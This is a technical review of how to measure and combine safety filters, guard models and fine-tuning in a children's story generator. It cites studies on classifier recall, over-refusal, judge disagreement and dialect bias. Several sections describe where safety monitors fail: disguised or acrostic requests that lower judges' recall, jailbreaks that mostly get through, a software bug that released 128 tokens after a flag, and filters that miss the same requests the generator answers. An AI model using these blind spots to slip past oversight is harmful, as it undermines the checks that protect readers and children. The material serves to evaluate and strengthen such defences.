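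The rewinding made users wait for 70 extra tokens on average, or 101 with reasoning, which takes 1.4 or 2 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The judge's quality score also rose, from 50.0 to 66.4 for direct answers, but this may only reflect the safety gain again if the judge gives harmful answers lower scores.

A publisher may not need streaming. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token story takes ten seconds to generate. Many families would accept that wait, and a classifier that reads the complete story can take the ending into account.

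### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the drawbacks of streaming filters in a large chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier for requests and another for responses, both aimed at information about weapons of mass destruction. A language model generated the training examples using a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the constitution.

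The response classifier learns to predict from each unfinished text whether the complete response will be harmful. If y is the final label and pₜ the predicted probability of harm after token t, the training loss is

L = λL_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. L_text, the loss for predicting the next token, helps stabilize training. The final label applies to every token, so the classifier can stop a response before the harmful part arrives, whereas the Qwen labels mark harm only once it has begun. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced pₜ with the highest probability so far in the response, because the software can't reverse a decision to stop.

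An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The team then added many more harmless topics to the constitution, made the training data more varied and recalibrated the thresholds. A new version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The improved method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74% with the prototype's broader policy, so the narrower topic accounts for part of the drop in refusals.

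The chemical weapons version increased computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, the chatbot blocked 95% of disguised requests for forbidden information with the classifiers and 14% without them.

The team also found a simple software error in the prototype that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. That is several sentences, enough to describe a violent scene. A publisher should therefore test what reaches the screen as well as the classifier's scores.

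*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that are more accurate and need less compute than earlier ones. One change was to replace separate judgments of the request and response with a classifier that reads both together. In tests by people paid to find weaknesses, this classifier had about half as many serious failures per query as the older design, but it used about 50% more compute. A story service could use such a classifier to apply a stricter rule when the request mentions a four-year-old.

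To save compute, the team ran a lighter classifier on all traffic and sent only what it flagged to a second, heavier one. In one version, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier's threshold has to be low because anything it misses never reaches the second. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't interrupt the user.

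In the final system, the first stage is a probe, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier. During training, the team averages the probe's scores over several neighboring tokens so that one odd token can't cause a whole response to be flagged. The system used less than a fortieth as much computation as their single classifier. If the older design still added about 24% to computation, the new one would add around 1%.

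In a test on live traffic with blocking turned off, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. The earlier figure of 0.38 points came from different traffic and a different policy, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is clearly large.

A story publisher should expect a higher rate, because instructions for making a nerve agent are rare in ordinary conversation and fairly easy to define, while mild fright appears in many good children's stories and parents disagree about how much is too much. The two-stage design would still save money. If a probe flagged 1,000 of every 10,000 stories, the publisher could afford to run a slow guard model on the full text of each one and have it list exactly what the rewriter needs to change.

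## Measuring safety and output quality together

A safety score is useful only alongside a quality score from the same system, measured on the same requests and at the same threshold. A pipeline can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, or avoid blocking any good stories by having no filter.

### What to measure

| Measure | What the tester records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
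| Unsafe rate | Unsafe stories that reach readers | How bad each one is |
| Severity | A grade for each unsafe story | Rare, very bad stories outside the sample |
| Blind preference | Which of two stories a reader prefers, without knowing which system wrote them | Sameness across many stories |
| Task success | Whether the story does what the request asked | Dullness |
| Variety | How much stories for the same request differ | Whether the different stories are any good |
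| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that end without a story | Stories that arrive but avoid the subject |

The unsafe rate needs to be measured both per request and per story returned, because the two rates can rank systems differently. Suppose one system answers 950 of 1,000 requests and five of its stories are unsafe, while another answers 500 of the same requests and four are unsafe. The second system has a lower unsafe rate per request (0.4% against 0.5%) but a higher rate per story (0.8% against 0.53%).

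*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) grades chatbot answers from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance with a harmful request, and counts 3 and above as harmful. That scale measures willingness to help, so instructions that would never work can still get a 5. A story publisher needs its own scale, perhaps with an unexplained threat at 3 and a graphic death at 5. The publisher should report the count at each level, because many parents would rather accept ten stories at level 3 than one at level 5.

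People should label at least a sample of outputs using the written policy, though they won't always agree. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose the same action for 85.5% of 27,819 items before any disagreements were resolved. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a "disputed" label for answers that don't fit "safe" or "unsafe". If readers of 3,000 stories find 12 unsafe and 8 disputed, the unsafe rate should be reported as a range, from 0.4% to 0.67%.

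To measure blind preference, the tester shows readers both stories in random order and counts a blocked story as a loss. If a filter blocks 10% of stories and leaves the rest unchanged, the filtered system should win 45% of comparisons. Leaving out the blocked stories would raise this to 50% and hide the effect of blocking. A language model can replace the human readers, but its choice may depend on the order, as *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) found when a model compared summaries written with and without guardrails. The tester can check for this by running each pair in both orders.

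Task success is measured with a checklist. The eight-sentence rewrite of the flower story would pass, and only a reader would object that little happens in it.

To measure variety, a tester can generate n stories for one request and compute

variety = 1 − average of sim(i, j) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs

Here sim is any similarity score between 0 and 1, and ten stories give 45 pairs. This measure detects a generator that repeats one safe plot, which a quality judge might miss. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a finding that "null models", which give the same output whatever the request, win surprisingly often on some automatic benchmarks. Variety still needs to be measured alongside quality, because random nonsense is also extremely varied.

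### Why the filter can't grade its own pipeline

If the filter also scores the outputs, the measured unsafe rate is always zero, no matter how much unsafe text it misses. The rewriting loop in the 2024 story generator had the same problem.

A different classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that a judge from the same company as the generator shares the generator's blind spots, although the paper promotes its own independent judge. Adding judges doesn't fix a weakness they all have. When Yang and colleagues tested seven judges on Chinese text, requests disguised as acrostics lowered the recall of every one.

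Two judges can agree on most answers simply because nearly all the answers are safe. *MUSE* (2026) compared a GPT-5.2 judge with WildGuard on 1,175 direct requests and found 98.3% agreement, but a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.65. Nearly all the answers were safe, so chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement. On multi-turn conversations, agreement fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28.

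Judges' agreement with people varies just as much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked four judges, including Llama Guard 3, against human labels on answers to adversarial requests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because the researchers labeled only answers that another judge had already called harmful, which left out the easy refusals. On a mixed set of 80 samples, *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that two language-model judges matched human ratings of final answers about as well as people matched one another (correlations of 0.82 and 0.78, respectively). Judges are probably good enough for clear cases but much weaker on borderline or disguised text.

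Dedicated guard models have the same problem. On Hu's test items, excluding the ethics set, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm. A low unsafe rate measured with either model would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

When a judge calls most outputs safe, a low error rate among its "safe" verdicts can produce more mistakes than a high error rate among its "unsafe" ones. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people relabeled 11.3% of a judge's "unsafe" answers as safe and disagreed with 1.7% of its "safe" ones. If those rates held for 10,000 stories and the judge called 100 unsafe, about 11 of the 100 would be safe and about 165 of the other 9,900 would be unsafe, for a true total of about 254 unsafe stories. The 1.7% comes from only 76 answers and would probably be lower where unsafe text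 is rare, but people still need to read some of the stories that the judge passed.

With enough human labels, a tester can correct the judge's figure. If the judge has recall r and false alarm rate f, then

true unsafe rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a judge with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 3% flags 7% of the original generator's stories and 4% of the fine-tuned generator's. Correcting for the judge's errors gives estimated unsafe rates of 5.2% and 1.3%. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the estimated unsafe rate by three-quarters, even though the share of flagged stories fell by less than half.

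The correction fails if r and f differ between the generators, and fine-tuning makes that likely. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the output style could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. The tester should therefore estimate r and f separately for each generator. The judge's instructions also need to stay fixed. When Hu swapped which letter meant "flag" and which meant "do not flag", two of four models changed from mostly over-flagging to mostly missing harm, or the reverse, on some test sets.

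### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Ordinary requests are a poor test of over-refusal because few come near the policy's limits. XSTest, the usual test, has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words or ambiguous phrasing, such as "how to kill a Python process?" It also has unsafe counterparts, as *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, so a system can't do well by answering everything.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports scores for diffusion language models. Every defended system in this table refused less than 1% of ordinary science, math and coding questions.

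| Defense | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2% |
| ReFuse, a classifier that reads internal numbers | 15.6% |
| Self-Reminder, added prompt text | 20.6% |
| RPO, added prompt text | 28.3% |

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, found far higher over-refusal rates for models that read images as well as text, ranging from 58% to 100% with the guards they tested. Four of the guards reached 100% with at least one of the two models, and QGuard did so with both. QGuard also let no unsafe answer through on their main test, because it blocked everything. They had generated a picture to go with each prompt, so their figures aren't comparable with those for text alone. Small differences on XSTest also deserve little weight, because with 250 prompts, a refusal rate of 12% has a margin of error of about four points.

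*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a newer benchmark, XSB, with 340 harmless prompts and 240 unsafe ones in 12 types, plus a version with longer conversations in which a model has to use what the user said earlier. It also separates full refusals from partial ones. This matters for stories, because a child who asks for a dragon and gets a tale about a friendly lizard has been partially refused. Broken output needs its own label, because a careless tester would count it as caution. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models answering in African languages often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their text was garbled or incomplete.

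Neither benchmark includes requests for children's stories, so a publisher should write a few hundred of its own. It could pair each harmless request, such as "a ghost who is scared of children" or "a knight who wants to kill time before dinner", with a similar one that is unsuitable. These requests test the input filter and the generator. Testing the output filter requires finished stories that are gentle but full of alarming words.

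### Comparing systems at equal over-refusal

Published comparisons often fix the threshold and let the false alarm rate vary between guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for instance, reports each guard's F1 at a threshold of 0.5, along with a measure that covers all thresholds. But of the 18 guards in *TRACE* (2026), some had much higher recall than precision at their usual settings, and others the reverse. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which reviewed defenses against poisoned documents in search systems, found 12 with no reported false alarm rate at the threshold in use.

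Here are invented results for two story pipelines. The figures in the last two columns are unsafe stories per 1,000 requests.

| Harmless requests refused | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 9 |
| 3% | 9 | 6 |
| 12% | 3 | 2 |

B is safer than A whenever the two refuse the same share of harmless requests. A looks twice as safe (3 against 6) if they are compared at their default thresholds, where A refuses 12% of harmless requests and B refuses 3%.

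For a full comparison, the tester plots each pipeline's unsafe rate against its output quality at each threshold, producing one curve per pipeline. The quality measure includes blocked requests. It could be, for example, the share of all requests that end in a story readers rate as good. A pipeline is better if it produces fewer unsafe stories at every level of quality. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much quality the publisher will give up for greater safety.

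To compare thresholds, the software generates and scores the drafts once, then applies each threshold to the saved scores. For resampling, it saves several drafts per request and picks the first one that passes. Rewriting requires new text whenever a lower threshold flags more drafts, so a tester might try only four or five thresholds.

The tester has to choose the threshold on one set of requests and report results on another. Hu does this for temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on half of the items and measuring calibration on the other half. Without the split, the reported result partly reflects luck. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a pipeline, all with a true unsafe rate of 1%, and tests each on its own 300 stories. There is a 63% chance that at least one version will show no unsafe stories, and the team will pick that one.

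### How many stories to read

If the true unsafe rate is p, the chance of finding nothing unsafe in n independent stories is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result still reasonably allows:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a publisher finds nothing wrong in 300 stories, the limit p is about 1%, so it could still send out 100 unsafe stories in a delivery of 10,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean stories. One unsafe story among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. These figures assume varied requests, because a tester learns much less from ten stories for each of 30 requests than from one story for each of 300.

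Comparing two systems takes even more reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 1% and a rate of 0.5%, a tester needs roughly 4,700 stories from each system. Berlin and Swanda's method of oversampling suspected positives and then reweighting reduces the work considerably.

Harder requests also produce more unsafe text to count. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to 0.9–3.4% of plain risky questions and 12–30% of disguised ones. Testers should report the two rates separately, because a combined average depends mostly on the share of disguised requests in the test.

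At these low rates, even careful readers can be wrong about most of the stories they mark, for the same reason that most of a good classifier's flags can be wrong. A second reader should check every story the first one marks.

### Who bears the errors

An average can hide poor results for some readers. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods of reducing toxicity in GPT-2: fine-tuning on nontoxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and picking the least toxic of ten drafts. For the first three, they used perplexity to measure how well the altered model predicted harmless tweets written by people. A rise in perplexity means the model has become worse at handling that kind of language.

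PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English, and strong GeDi steering raised that ratio to almost 400. Human raters also found that the text generated with all four methods strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English.

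Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of abuse. Fine-tuning on "clean" text then removes the dialect along with the insults. Part of the damage came from training on news-site comments and testing on tweets. GPT-2 is also very old, but the cause they describe doesn't depend on which model generates the text.

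Current guards still react to which people a text mentions. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guards on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, with "controversial" counted as unsafe, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. Both also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The sentences weren't matched, so differences in content may explain some of the gap. But two annotators who read 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those the guards flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 91.3% isn't a normal false alarm rate.

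Language makes an even bigger difference. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested guards in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless texts that resemble hate speech, such as replies that condemn it. Here are four of the languages:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
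|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both guards miss far more hate speech in Hindi than in English, even though their false-alarm rates are lowest in Hindi, so a tester has to report both error rates for every group. The guards were built to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, which probably makes all the error rates worse than in normal use but doesn't explain why the gaps between languages are so wide.

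Evidence on African American English is less direct. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which supply the quality score in reinforcement learning, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on text in the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models preferred standard English continuations even after text in the dialect. Neither result measures how often a guard wrongly flags the dialect, but both suggest that training could make a model less likely to use it for a grandmother's dialogue in a story, even before a filter checks the output.

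A publisher can check this with matched requests that differ only in dialect, names or family. *Not Safe for All* (2026) uses this design for image generators, with the same prompts in five English dialects. But small groups will show gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with ten groups of 100 cases, all with a true error rate of 10%, the best and worst groups will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. Reliably detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher takes about 200 cases per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

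### The minimum experiment

Five versions of the system are enough to separate the effects of fine-tuning, filtering and resampling.

| Generator | Output filter | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | – |
| Original | Yes | Refuse |
| Fine-tuned | No | – |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | Refuse |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | Try up to two more drafts, then refuse |

All five answer the same requests with the same generation settings. The two filtered generators need thresholds that give equal over-refusal rates. The filtered versions can reuse the unfiltered drafts, so the software needs only four drafts per request, one from the original generator and three from the fine-tuned one.

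Reading all 6,000 first drafts from 3,000 ordinary requests would take 200 hours at two minutes each. A faster plan is to have the filter and two unrelated judges score every draft, then have people read all the drafts that any of these three classifiers flags and 1,000 of the rest, without knowing which generator wrote them. If the classifiers flag 500 drafts and the readers find nothing unsafe among the 1,000, about 16 of the 5,500 unflagged drafts could still be unsafe. Readers should also check the replacement drafts that the resampling version would deliver.

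To measure quality, readers judge about 400 pairs of stories for each important comparison, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. The few hundred alarming but harmless requests and the matched sets for different groups are run separately.

The publisher should write down the main measures and the highest acceptable over-refusal rate before anyone sees the results. It should also compare the filter's recall on drafts from the two generators. If recall is much lower on drafts from the fine-tuned generator, a different classifier would probably help more than a stricter threshold.

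## Comparing the combined pipeline with simpler filtering

Fine-tuning a generator takes data, labeling and computing time, so a developer who already has a filter needs to know how much fine-tuning would help. The most direct evidence comes from older experiments, including one in which cleaner training data cut the toxic text that got past an output filter by about three-quarters. Most newer studies don't measure this benefit because they test filters on generators that weren't fine-tuned for the task.

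### Safety trained in or added as a filter

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried two uses of the same classifier on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion weights. In the filtered version, the classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the software changed the subject by suggesting a random topic. In the trained version, they ran the classifier over the training conversations, replaced the reply in every flagged example with a similar change of subject, and fine-tuned the chatbot on the result. This version then ran without a filter.

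The test used 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. Each version wrote the next reply, and three people judged each reply.

| Version | Replies judged safe |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% |
| Safety trained in | 75.6% |
| Same classifier as a filter | 87.2% |
| Better classifier as a filter | 94.4% |
| Better classifier plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

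The trained version failed about twice as often as the filtered one, probably because the chatbot learned only a rough copy of the classifier's judgment and so added its own mistakes to the classifier's. The filter could also often react to the user's message alone, because many of the messages were offensive. When a user boasted of making fun of old people, the original chatbot agreed that they were gross, while a filtered version offered to talk about Gary Numan. A story publisher wouldn't have this advantage, because a request for a story about a magical flower contains nothing for an input filter to detect.

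The better classifier was trained on about 5,000 additional conversations like those in the test. Switching to it raised the share of safe replies by seven percentage points without retraining the chatbot. It also interrupted ordinary conversation less often, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the first filter. People who compared whole conversations did not significantly prefer the original chatbot to the trained version or either filtered one.

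None of the versions combined trained-in safety with a filter, so the results don't show what training adds once a filter is in place. Xu and colleagues do point out one benefit of training, which is that anyone who downloads a chatbot can remove its filter but can't easily remove what it has learned.

### Filtered training data with an output filter

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested the combination in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained generators with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, one on a full collection of web text and the others on versions without the documents that Perspective, a toxicity classifier, had scored above a threshold. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents.

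For the output filter, the team used a different classifier and a form of resampling. The software generated up to four drafts and stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, it used the draft with the lowest score. The team also tried PPLM, which steers a generator by adjusting its internal numbers.

The generators produced 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of the 25 as toxic.

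| Method | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training data | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM and strictest data | 37% | 9% |
| PPLM and output filter | 23% | 3% |
| Strictest data and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

The output filter was the best single method here, and adding cleaner data helped it a great deal. Adding PPLM to that pair brought no further improvement by this measure. With continuations of up to 100 tokens, however, the strictest data did better than the output filter on toxic prompts (24% against 29%), and the two together gave 5%. The benefit of combining them is therefore a more reliable finding than their ranking, especially for texts as long as stories.

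Cleaner data and the output filter together reduced toxicity about as much as two independent protections would. If every continuation carried the same risk, the figures for toxic prompts would mean that 7.8% of single continuations were toxic with no protection, 2.1% with the most strictly filtered data, 1.5% with the output filter and 0.33% with both. Cleaner data alone leaves 27% of the toxic continuations, and the output filter alone leaves 19%. Two independent protections would together leave about 5% of them, for a toxicity rate of 0.39%, close to the 0.33% estimated for both. These estimates are rough because some prompts are much riskier than others.

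Perspective was also used both to select the training data and to score the results, so no figure in the table counts toxic text that it can't recognize. Human ratings give some reassurance, since their toxicity scores fell along with the automatic ones. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per version.

Human raters found that, after the strongest treatments, most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 weren't toxic. Among continuations scoring above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the ordinary generator to 30.2% for the one trained on the strictest data. Pushing the automatic score lower might therefore mostly remove harmless mentions of gay people.

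The two methods had different drawbacks. Raters' scores for grammar, clarity and consistency changed by at most four percentage points. But the generator trained on the strictest data predicted ordinary text only about as well as one a third of its size, and its accuracy on a test of long passages fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The output filter doesn't affect the generator's abilities, but it requires up to four drafts for each text.

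A publisher can't expect the same benefit from fine-tuning, because these generators were trained on much less toxic text from the start, while a ready-made generator has already learned from everything in its training data. The experiment always returned a continuation, so it also gives no information about over-refusal.

### A full pipeline at Google

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot with up to 137 billion weights that acted as its own classifier. After writing a possible reply, the model predicted how people would rate it for safety and quality. This took only a few extra tokens because the model had already processed the conversation.

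The classifier worked in two places. It selected 800,000 turns of conversation from 2.5 million for fine-tuning. When the chatbot was running, it also discarded candidate replies with poor safety scores, and the software ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

On 1,458 turns from conversations meant to provoke the model, people judged 94.6% of replies safe, up from 88.0%, so the share of unsafe replies fell by more than half. On a separate set of ordinary conversations, the share of sensible replies rose from 80.2% to 92.8%, and the share of interesting ones rose from 15.8% to 23.2%.

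Filters usually reduce quality or leave it unchanged, but this system improved both quality and safety. The ranking step probably contributed, since it chose the best of the safe candidates instead of the first. A story publisher could do the same by generating four drafts, dropping the flagged ones and showing the liveliest of the rest.

Thoppilan and colleagues report results for fine-tuning and filtering together, so either one could account for most of the improvement. Model size mattered much less. The smallest model with both fine-tuning and filtering, at 2 billion parameters, gave safe replies 93.8% of the time, more often than the 137-billion-parameter model with neither, though the smaller model had also learned to look up facts.

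By 2024, developers were adding filters to generators that already had extensive safety training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, as a supplement to that training. Developers can switch it on for particular kinds of harm. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested Llama Guard on requests for help with cyberattacks. Filtering both requests and answers cut violations by 50.4% for the largest Llama 3 model and 53.9% for the next largest.

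The filter blocked 2% of borderline but acceptable requests when it checked only answers, and 10% when it checked requests too. These figures show that a filter can add a lot to safety training, but not how much the training would add to a filter, because the comparison starts from models that already had safety training.

### Instructions and filters without fine-tuning

Developers who can't change a generator's weights can still give it written safety instructions. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested 48 combinations of instructions and filter settings on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each of four instructions was on or off, and the filter was either off or set to one of two thresholds. The test used 50 prompts asking for malware, 50 jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and 50 harmless prompts.

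| Instructions | Filter threshold | Malware | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No filter | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| None | 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| None | 0.8 | 38% | 90% | 32% |
| All four | No filter | 50% | 96% | 32% |
| All four | 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 22% |
| All four | 0.8 | 44% | 94% | 24% |

The last three columns show the share of replies that a classifier called harmful. At first sight, the filter helps more than the instructions and neither does much against jailbreaks, but the numbers are too noisy to rank the combinations. With 50 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points. On identical drafts, a threshold of 0.5 blocks everything that a threshold of 0.8 blocks and more. Yet without instructions, the 0.8 filter appears safer on malware. (The study calls the 0.8 setting "strict", although it blocks less.)

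The scoring is a bigger problem, because the same classifier filtered the replies and graded them. The software replaced every reply that scored at or above the 0.5 threshold with a fixed refusal. If the grading used the same cut-off, the replies it still counted as harmful must have been those refusals. A refusal can score as harmful because the classifier reads the prompt along with the reply. The 90% for jailbreaks may therefore be a poor measure of how many dangerous answers got through.

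The study's search method is more useful than its results. An optimization program called Optuna tried 24 combinations of settings on ten prompts per set, and Abdulkadir then retested the best five on all 50. This took roughly an eighth of the time of the full search and found settings about as good. A publisher with many settings to choose from could do the same with larger samples, and should test the chosen settings on new requests. The filter added only about 0.1 seconds per reply, compared with 7 to 9 seconds for generation.

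### One filter or two stages

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, ran a larger test with Jev, the commercial classifier that Lee and colleagues used as a training reward. They generated text with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model they didn't fine-tune for the test. Of the 970 prompts, 720 were harmful and 250 only looked alarming.

The researchers compared an input filter with a tiered system. The input filter blocked any prompt that scored at least 0.5. The tiered system blocked prompts scoring at least 0.9 and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the generator wrote a reply, and Jev checked it before the user saw it. They later adjusted the thresholds of both systems so that each refused 4% of the harmless prompts.

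| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered system | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Input filter, adjusted | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered system, adjusted | 3.9% | 4.0% |

With the original thresholds, the tiered system seems to be slightly less safe than the input filter alone but to make far fewer needless refusals. Raising the input filter's threshold to 0.765 gave the same refusal rate as the tiered system and fewer answers to harmful prompts. The adjusted tiered system was slightly better than the adjusted filter, by about five prompts out of 720.

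Even that small advantage may be luck, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for the results. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, both systems answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones. The tiered system selected this way never used its second stage. Both systems went well over the 10% refusal limit set during tuning, which is a good reason to use far more than 250 harmless prompts.

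Checking the replies helped a little. In the original tiered system, Jev checked 79 replies and blocked 13, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. One of the blocked replies answered a question about choking an opponent in judo. Jev was given only the reply, without the question that showed the user was asking about a sport. A classifier given both might have allowed the reply.

A reply counted as "answered" isn't always harmful. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered generator's answers to harmful prompts and judged six safe. The answer rate also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. With the original input filter, the generator answered 0.4% of the harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection and 7.5% of those from XSTest, the over-refusal test.

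### What recent studies leave untested

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to test both a fine-tuned and an untuned generator with and without the same filter. The Qwen Team tested a streaming filter and reinforcement learning, but only separately.

Ball and Haupt made a more direct comparison, testing filtered systems before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the harmful text that users of Qwen2.5 7B saw, but additional tests make the cause uncertain. When they trained generators on the helpfulness score alone, with no term for the filter, neither this method nor the full one was clearly better. In another version, where the reward also depended on the prompt, the fine-tuned generators were more harmful than the originals in three of four comparisons. Fine-tuning for a filtered system can therefore make it worse, so a developer has to test the whole system again after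 training.

### Why protections don't simply multiply

Suppose a generator answers 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of them. If the two made unrelated mistakes, 1% of harmful requests would get past both. But the filter might miss 40% of the requests that this generator answers. For 1,000 harmful requests, the counts would then be:

| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
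| Generator refuses | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Generator answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Four percent get past both, not 1%. Most of the filter's catches are requests that the generator would have refused anyway. In general,

share that gets past both = a × mₐ

where a is the share of harmful requests that the generator answers, and mₐ is the filter's miss rate on those requests alone. The usual shortcut replaces mₐ with the filter's overall miss rate, which is 10% here. Published tests of filters normally report only the overall rate.

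*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this overlap with Gemma-4-31B as the generator. Seven classifiers, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, judged 647 harmful requests. In the test condition closest to the invented example, the generator answered 71 of the requests (11%) at least once in eight tries. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

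| Guard model | Missed, all requests | Missed, answered requests | Past both if unrelated | Past both in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 31% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 27% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 65% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% | 61% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

Two to three times as many requests got past both the generator and the classifier as the shortcut predicts. Only 71 requests were answered, so the exact rates are uncertain, but in every condition, every classifier caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The generator and the classifiers apparently have trouble recognizing many of the same requests as harmful.

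Adding a second classifier didn't solve the problem. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both classifiers missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. When a pair flagged a request if either classifier did, and the pair's combined false alarms were limited to 1%, no pair beat the best single classifier.

The Jev study showed no such overlap. Its input filter passed 22 harmful prompts, and the generator answered 17 of them, or 77%, close to the 73% it answered overall. However, 22 prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, and the small generator refused so few prompts that little overlap was possible. Overlap becomes a bigger problem as the generator gets safer, because more of the requests it still answers are difficult ones.

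Karne's classifiers classified requests, some by using the generator's internal numbers, and none had access to the finished answer. An output filter has more information, so it may overlap less with the generator. Welbl and colleagues found no harmful overlap between cleaner data and an output filter, at least by Perspective's scores. For stories, the number to measure is the filter's recall on the unsafe stories that the fine-tuned generator writes.

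Needless refusals tend to add up, however. If a generator refuses 3% of harmless requests and a filter blocks 3% of the rest, almost 6% of harmless requests go unanswered. Some pairs of protections therefore add much less safety than expected, but nearly as many needless refusals as expected.

### When a filter is enough

The case for fine-tuning depends mostly on how often the original generator breaks the policy. A hypothetical example has 10,000 story requests and a filter that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable stories. The filter's recall falls after fine-tuning because the remaining unsafe stories are harder to spot.

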